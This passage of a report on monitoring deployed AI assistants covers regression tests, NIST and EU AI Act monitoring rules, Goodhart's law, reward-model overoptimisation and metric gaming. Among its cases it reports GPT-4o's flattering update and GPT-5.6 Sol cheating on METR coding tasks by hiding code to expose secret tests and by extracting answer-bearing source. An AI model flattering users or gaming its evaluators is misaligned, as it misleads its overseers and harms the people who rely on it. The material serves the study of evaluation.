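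Smaller changes go undetected. If the new version doubles the rate of wrong promises, the group can expect two in a year instead of one. Detection depends on the number of conversations, not the percentage of users. A developer with 100 million conversations a day could expose 1 percent of users to a new version and see a 1-in-10,000 failure about 100 times in a day.

Some failures appear or become serious only at full scale. Anthropic's routing fault became serious only when the company rebalanced the load across its servers. A trick for getting refunds goes undiscovered until there are enough customers for one of them to find it. Other failures take time to appear. Gift returns arrive in January, and a customer may claim a falsely promised refund weeks after the trial has ended. Widening the release in steps helps catch failures that depend on scale, but it won't catch slow ones in time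 if the company takes each step before the slow evidence from the last one has arrived.

A small release limits the damage only when damage grows with the number of users. It would not limit the ruinous failure, because one conversation in the trial group could expose every customer's records.

### Turning incidents into tests

When the company finds a wrong promise, it can save the conversation and test every later version of the assistant on it. Programmers call this a regression test because it checks whether an old fault has returned.

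*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a procedure for monitoring a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. Each answer the receptionist gives gets a score, as in an ordinary test. If the score is low or a reviewer objects, the team records a failure case with the question, the language, the system version, the rule that the answer broke and whether anyone has fixed the failure. The team then adds the case to a set of tests that later versions must pass.

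Meng's small pilot also shows why averages can't replace such records. The receptionist answered 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and its 81 answers averaged 23.15 out of 24. But scores for one question differed by up to nine points between languages, and an automatic judge rated some low-scoring answers as excellent. Meng, who works for a technology company, does not claim that the procedure has reduced failures yet.

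Regression tests for language models need more care than those for ordinary programs. If the assistant would repeat a wrong promise in 5 percent of attempts, one correct answer is little evidence that the problem is fixed, and it takes about 60 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure again. The company should also vary the wording of the saved conversation, because a new line in the assistant's instructions may fix only the original version.

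Even a large collection of such tests covers only failures that somebody has already recognised. After the second fault, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check would catch another stray Thai word, but not a fault that made Claude's answers fluent but slightly wrong.

### What official bodies say and require

The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on 87 papers and the views of some 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, according to whether the system:

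- still works as intended (functionality)
- gives consistent service across its infrastructure (operations)
- is transparent and of high quality for the people who use it (human factors)
- resists attack and misuse (security)
- follows the rules that apply to it (compliance)
- benefits people at large (large-scale impacts).

Anthropic's faults show how these can overlap, since trouble in operations first appeared as a loss of functionality.

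Rao and colleagues mainly document what nobody yet knows how to do well, and their report imposes no duties on anyone. They say that best practices, proven methods and even shared vocabulary are still at an early stage. The difficulties they list include detecting drift, keeping logs across scattered infrastructure and getting companies to share information about incidents. Basic questions also remain open, such as who should monitor, how often, and how much to automate.

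Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use these data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems, which addresses the sort of trouble that the two booksellers' pricing programs caused. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices, but an assistant that handles shop returns does not seem to qualify.

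Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It does not postpone Article 72. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, provisions that the amendments left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as already in force for AI in regulated products.

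This may mean little in practice, because Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The amended Act also covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this seems to exempt most of the systems that providers could be monitoring now. The Commission was due to issue a binding template for monitoring plans in February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template instead, so the guidance may arrive 13 months after the duty formally began.

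The Act's definition of a serious incident also limits what authorities will learn. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the term covers faults that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses that harm nobody and break no such law, though these can be warnings, as the damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights were.

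## How optimising a measure breaks it

The company measures how well its assistant is doing by counting the conversations that end without a call to staff, and somebody will want to improve that count. The company could reward the assistant for such conversations during training, or write 100 versions of the instructions and keep the one with the best count. Either way, the count may no longer show how well the assistant is doing.

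### A good measure that becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as what occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

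On this definition, the proxy must have tracked the goal before anyone optimised it. If the company had judged replies by their politeness, and polite replies had never solved more problems than curt ones, the measure would have lacked construct validity from the start, and old records would show it. By contrast, old records would support the count of conversations without a call, because customers whose problems the assistant had solved did call less often. A proxy can therefore have sound evidence behind it and still stop tracking the goal when a company uses it as a target.

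### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the company tests 100 versions of the instructions on a few hundred conversations each, the winner is probably good, but it probably also got easy customers by chance.

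In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The assistant's existing replies run from 20 to 200 words, and the longer ones may solve more problems because they explain more. Training for length could produce replies of 2,000 words, which customers don't read. The company could not have seen this problem in the old data, because it contained no replies that long.

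Causal Goodhart occurs when the company changes the proxy without changing whatever made it track the goal. Easy questions lead to both short conversations and solved problems, so short conversations tend to be successful. Cutting every conversation off after four messages makes conversations shorter without making the questions easier.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. Suppose the company pays a contractor a bonus for every conversation that ends without a call. The contractor can earn it by hiding the phone number. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them.

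### Picking the best of 100

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let *G* be the true quality of a version of the instructions and *E* the error in measuring it. Assume they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy is their sum, *M* = *G* + *E*, so its standard deviation is √2.

The highest of 100 independent standard normal values is about 2.51 on average. The best of 100 versions therefore scores about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, on the proxy. To find its true quality, note that *G* and *E* have the same distribution. If their sum is *m*, neither has a larger expected value than the other, so

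E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m*/2.

The winner's expected true quality is about 1.77, or half its score, and the rest is luck. If the variances of *G* and *E* differ, the fraction is Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)) instead of one half.

A company that knows these variances can correct for the luck by halving the score. *Embedded Agency* considers regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to deal with for this reason. Selection is also worth doing because the winner is much better than an average version. A perfect measure, though, would have found one with a quality of 2.51. Trying 10,000 versions would raise the winner's score to 5.45 and its expected quality to 2.72.

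The proxy is less informative among the best versions. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all versions but only about 0.30 within the top 1 percent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign, meaning that the correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter but true quality keeps rising.

### When a few errors are enormous

The pattern is benign only because large errors are very rare under a bell curve. The height of a standard normal curve at *x* is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2). A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, with a relative likelihood of e^(−25), or from a quality of 0 and an error of 10, with a relative likelihood of e^(−50). A very high score is therefore much more likely to come from good quality and good luck than from luck alone.

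Now suppose that the error is never below 1 and exceeds any larger *x* with probability 1/*x*³. This might happen if a loophole in the scoring occasionally gave a version a score that was far too high. One version in 1,000 has an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. Nearly all scores of 10 or more therefore come from versions of fairly ordinary quality with a very large error.

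The expected true quality of the versions that the company keeps is as follows:

| Versions kept | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Best 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Best one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, strict selection does no better than picking a version at random. Yet this proxy would have looked like the better one before selection, because its correlation with quality over all versions is 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the proxy with the bell-curve error.

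A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then the expected quality of candidates that score above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

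Both results assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is untrue of real reward signals. They give an example in which the error has a thin tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but varies only for versions with a quality between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre versions. As selection gets stricter, expected quality goes to 1, because versions with quality near 1 need a slightly smaller positive error to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection soon stops helping in either case.

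When a measure's errors depend on quality, selecting on the measure can also do harm instead of just failing to help. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. In that case, expected quality falls to the lowest possible value as selection gets stricter.

### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. It studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train a language model.

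Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true measure of quality. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on one of the smaller reward models and measured how the gold reward changed.

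The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved the answers using the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimised answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after optimisation to its probability before. For best-of-*n* selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

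Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *a* and *b* be positive constants fitted to the data. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold reward followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

The slope of the reward is *a* − 2*bd*, so the reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*). It falls back to zero at twice that distance.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

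The slope is now *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, which is zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. The peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the reward is *b*e^(*a*/*b* − 1). The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance (about 2.7 times). Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n* selection. The gold reward peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would take over 40 times as much computation and reduce the gold reward to 1.16, while the proxy score would keep rising.

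The first term of the formula, *ad*, resembles the selection example. The highest of *n* normal values grows roughly as √(2 log *n*), and the KL divergence grows roughly as log *n*, so the gain is roughly proportional to *d*. Gao and colleagues attribute the term with *b* mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers look less and less like those the reward model learned from. They had seen something similar in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

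The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave a higher gold reward. But the gold reward was itself only a model's score, so if both reward models gave high scores to an answer that people would have hated, the curves would have shown an improvement.

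### What newer experiments confirm and change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They confirm that the gain at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and they add the effect of data. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

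√min(log *M*, *K*).

Developers should therefore let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*. Leaving constants aside, ten times as much data justifies increasing the KL divergence by 2.3. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by about 12 percent. Unlike the 2022 curves, this formula levels off instead of falling. Developers can use it to estimate how much optimisation their data supports, but not how much damage further optimisation would do.

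A proxy's accuracy before optimisation may be a poor guide to how well it works as a training target. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges that read two stories and choose the better one. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when the judges' choices were used to train a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges led to better peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons.

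In one case, a more accurate judge produced a better story-writing model in a short training run but a worse one in a long run. The judge, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge on 83.2 percent of the fixed pairs, up from 60.0 percent before its own training. The story-writing model that learned from it peaked at 803 on a chess-style rating scale, then fell to 501. With the untrained judge, the story-writing model peaked lower but was at 542 at the same point in training.

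Raychev and colleagues trained the judges that reasoned differently from those that didn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive overall.

There is less evidence that heavy tails caused these declines. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked like a bell curve. They therefore suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves came from dependence, meaning that the answers the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad. They did not check every possible answer, and later reward signals may behave differently.

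### Why a past correlation is not enough

A company measures the correlation between its proxy and its goal on the outputs it already has. Optimisation then causes a distribution shift by changing those outputs. This shift is worse than the one caused by gift returns in January, because optimisation favours any output that scores well, including those that do so only because of mistakes in the scoring. Customers returning gifts are not looking for the assistant's weaknesses.

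Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 conversations end without a call, and that the assistant has solved the problem in 720 of those. Staff solve the problems of the 200 customers who call. The company then trains the assistant to avoid calls, and the number of conversations that end without one rises to 950. The additional 150 customers may have stayed away only because the assistant falsely promised them a refund. In that case, the assistant would still solve only 720 problems, not the 855 expected from its earlier 90 percent success rate, and staff would solve another 50. The measure would have risen from 80 to 95 percent, while the share of customers with a solved problem would have fallen from 92 to 77 percent.

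Before the training, the company could tell from a call to staff that the assistant had failed. The training removed this signal without fixing the failure. It also made false promises more common, so the company's earlier estimate of how often they occur is out of date.

To find out whether the proxy still works, the company has to check a fresh sample of the optimised replies against the goal itself. A check before release may not be enough, because customers react to the replies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) argues that such tests miss what happens when an algorithm changes the environment it operates in.

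### Is breakdown inevitable?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should expect their proxies to break. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never achieves its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the size of the model are all limited.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy, since nobody can write down everything that people want.
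3. Whether strong optimisation of a proxy does harm depends on the tails of its error, which nobody can know without a formula for the goal.
4. A general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that the proxy ignores, so the error is unlikely to have a thin tail.
5. Harm is therefore a "plausible default", and since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

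The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they establish only that the proxy has errors. The proxy in the selection example also has large errors, yet optimising it never reduces quality. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which gives a reason to expect large errors but doesn't measure any. The scores that Kwa and colleagues measured looked thin-tailed, although the 2022 curves show that quality can fall in practice even with thin tails. Breakdown is a serious possibility under strong optimisation, but Maier and colleagues have not shown that it is inevitable.

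The third step also makes the problem look harder than it is. The company has no formula for good service, but its staff can read 500 replies and say which ones solved the customer's problem. Even if the company cannot predict when the measure will stop tracking good service, it may still be able to notice once that has happened.

### What helps, and when it fails

A developer can limit optimisation by trying fewer candidates or by penalising a large KL divergence from the starting model. This works if staying close to that model keeps the errors small, but it fails when the errors have heavy tails. With the 1/*x*³ error, a score of a million occurs about once in 10¹⁸ answers. Raising its frequency to once in 100,000 adds 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The model looks far better and almost unchanged, though its real quality is the same. Limiting the developer's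 own optimisation also doesn't stop a contractor from hiding the phone number.

Early stopping means halting optimisation when true quality peaks. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect. The company doesn't have to find the peak exactly. For best-of-*n* selection, missing it by a fraction *f* of its distance from the starting point loses a fraction *f*² of the best gain, so a 20 percent error loses 4 percent. But somebody has to measure true quality during the optimisation, and slow evidence, such as refund claims, may come too late. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a possible case in which quality falls before it improves, so stopping at the first decline would be a mistake. The peak in average quality also gives no information about ruinous failures that are too rare to affect the average.

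Using several measures reduces the luck in the winner's score. If the company averages four proxies with independent bell-curve errors, the expected quality of the best of 100 versions rises from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of each error's variance is common to all four, it rises only to 1.97, and adding more proxies cannot raise it above 2.05. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but does not eliminate it. Averaging also works poorly when errors are heavy-tailed, since one enormous error can dominate the average. Taking the lowest of the four scores is safer, unless the same loophole inflates all four.

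Developers can also collect new human judgements as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. If they divide the optimisation into *k* rounds of length *d*/*k*, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

*k* × (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) + *bd* log *k*.

The last term is the benefit of the new judgements. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula must fail for very short rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots, in which case *b* would change.

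A held-out measure is one that nobody optimises. The company might have staff check 200 random replies a month against the refund policy and keep the results from the people who tune the assistant. In the selection example, the winner would score 1.77 on average on a second measurement with independent error, which is its expected true quality. But if the staff believe the same false promises as the customers, their check will have the same error as the proxy.

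The measure also stops being held out once the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions have the same score on the original proxy, and the company keeps the one that does best on the staff check. That version will score about 2.3 above the average of the 20, but its real quality will be only about 0.8 above average. The company would need another measure to learn how good its choice was, and that measure would become less independent each time the company rejected a version because of a bad result on it.

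## Metric gaming in deployed systems

Several things could distort the company's count of conversations that end without a call. Training could teach the assistant to discourage calls, the company could publish only its best month, staff could close difficult conversations early, and customers could learn which words get them a refund. All of these have counterparts in real products.

Gaming a measure means raising it because somebody uses it, without serving the goal behind it. This doesn't require intent, so a model trained on a flawed reward signal can do it. A measure can also rise much faster than the results that matter without being gamed. A company that mistakes this for gaming may look for someone to blame instead of looking for the bottleneck that limits those results.

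### A more agreeable ChatGPT

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

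The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

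An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. The main signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is above 25 percent. Suppose the weight starts at 10 percent and each of two changes adds 10 points. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead.

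Before the release, OpenAI saw generally good results from its offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) and from an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its published guidelines discourage flattery and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the new version on the basis of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

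The record shows that the measurement was missing, but the role of the ratings is less certain. OpenAI calls its causal account an "early assessment" and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* says that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect even stronger, but OpenAI, its source, saw this only in some cases and had no evidence that memory increases flattery in general.

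If OpenAI's account is right, the case involved both a bad proxy and a missing measurement, and the two were connected. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between replies and how much they used the product. A model that had learned to earn good ratings through flattery would do well in the test too, because the test used much the same proxy as training. A separate test for flattery would have exposed the problem whatever its cause.

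OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when the figures look good. It is hard to know how reliable those impressions are as a warning, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### A test score with three values

A model can also get round a scorer during a test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

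METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. As with calculator hacking, the model could get a good score without doing the work that the score stood for. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

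| Attempts that cheated count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A smaller example shows why no rule for scoring cheating gives the right answer. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester discards those four tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The tester wants to know how many of the four the model could have solved honestly, but the test does not show this. Discarding them assumes they were no harder than the rest, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks it cannot otherwise do.

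METR's usual rule can also give too low a figure if the model cheated on tasks it could have done without cheating, or too high a figure if METR failed to notice some of the cheating. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The warning appeared in the records of the model's actions, and a count of passed tasks would have hidden it. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect cheating rates, so a rate measured on these tasks does not predict how often the model would cheat when working for a customer. In its later investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored.

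### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can raise a score without changing their model at all. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess players. Leaving ties aside, if models A and B have scores *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

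1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on the site shortly before launching Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A developer could see how each version did, release the winner and keep the other scores private. The winner's score would then include some luck, as in the company's search through 100 sets of instructions.

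To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, correctly notes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who enters many versions benefits from this noise. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

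LMArena estimates a smaller benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. More votes make each score more accurate, which reduces the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues also report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but LMArena objects that the size of this gain depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice of spread. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, apparently from the same simulation, so neither figure is good evidence of the real effect.

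The two sides also disagree about score gains that are not due to luck. Votes cast after a release gradually correct a score that luck has inflated, but they do not lower the score of a version that voters really do prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A developer could choose the first, and new votes might well confirm the choice. The operators, quoted in The Decoder, think it is good if testing helps models to suit millions of people's preferences. But people can also like a model that flatters them, as the users in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did.

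To measure how far a model can adapt to Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but did little for other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is therefore unknown.

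Users had some warning of a problem with Llama 4's score. When Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on the public leaderboard in April 2025, people who tried it were puzzled because they thought it worse than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats the likely explanation that Meta had entered a slightly different version, tuned for conversation. If so, the public score measured a model that users didn't have.

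Many of Singh's colleagues work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and the site lists the models it has retired. If a developer gives the public early access to a model on the site, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them, and Arena has not adopted the critics' main proposal, to publish every result.

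### Doubling the output of programmers

A target for staff carries the same risk. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a packaged change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the unnamed company and 196,212 of their pull requests.

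The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. They are less sure of the size of this increase than that AI caused one, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

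He and colleagues checked whether staff had gamed the target in four ways:

- **Timing.** Pressure from the target should have raised everyone's count soon after the announcement. The change at that date was only about 10 percent, and most of the increase followed each developer's own use of AI.
- **Size.** Splitting work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests shorter. Instead, the median length rose from 35 lines to 61.
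- **Type.** Developers could have added trivial changes. But new features per developer grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, while routine maintenance grew no faster than the total.
- **Hours.** Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Together these checks make widespread gaming unlikely, but some are weaker than others. If AI tools write longer code for the same job, developers could split their work into more pull requests and each one could still be longer. Some of the bug fixes may also repair faults that AI introduced. The researchers say the checks do not show the value of the added code.

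The count hid a change in how the company reviewed code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that a person commented on in a review fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

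A pull request merged in April 2026 was therefore weaker evidence that someone had checked the change carefully than one merged in early 2025, even if nobody had tried to game the count. Managers could have seen this at any time in the same records, but the target did not require them to look. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, would not show up in that figure.

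### More code, but few more releases

Extra code may not turn into useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all the tools made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

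The gap between commits and releases is slightly smaller when both figures exclude agents that work without supervision, with commits up 140 percent and releases up 30 percent. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for these agents because the agents cannot publish software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do, such as reviewing and launching software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. A low value means that more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard formula for such cases, if *A* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and the two matter equally, output is

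*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Both amounts start at 1, so output starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, because *A*⁻³ cannot fall below zero. This example assumes equal weights, but it shows how a large gain in one step can produce a much smaller gain in output.

The researchers also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data do not show which explanation is right.

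This is a gap between activity and results. The study gives no evidence of gaming, because it does not examine any target that the developers were trying to meet. An organisation that counted commits would nonetheless overestimate its progress. Counting releases would give a better warning, and counting users would be better still, though that warning would come later.

Staff sometimes game a measure outright. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, May 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Amazon had said token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers were watching it. A Meta employee had built a similar leaderboard, and The Decoder reports that some people at the company left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came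 down two days after the news broke, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had removed it without being asked.

Token use is much easier to inflate than the number of merged pull requests. An employee can do it alone, at the employer's expense, and nobody has to approve the result. Wasted and useful tokens count equally toward the total, so nobody can detect the padding from the total alone. Anyone who read a sample of the tasks would notice it quickly.

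### Predictions that change their subject

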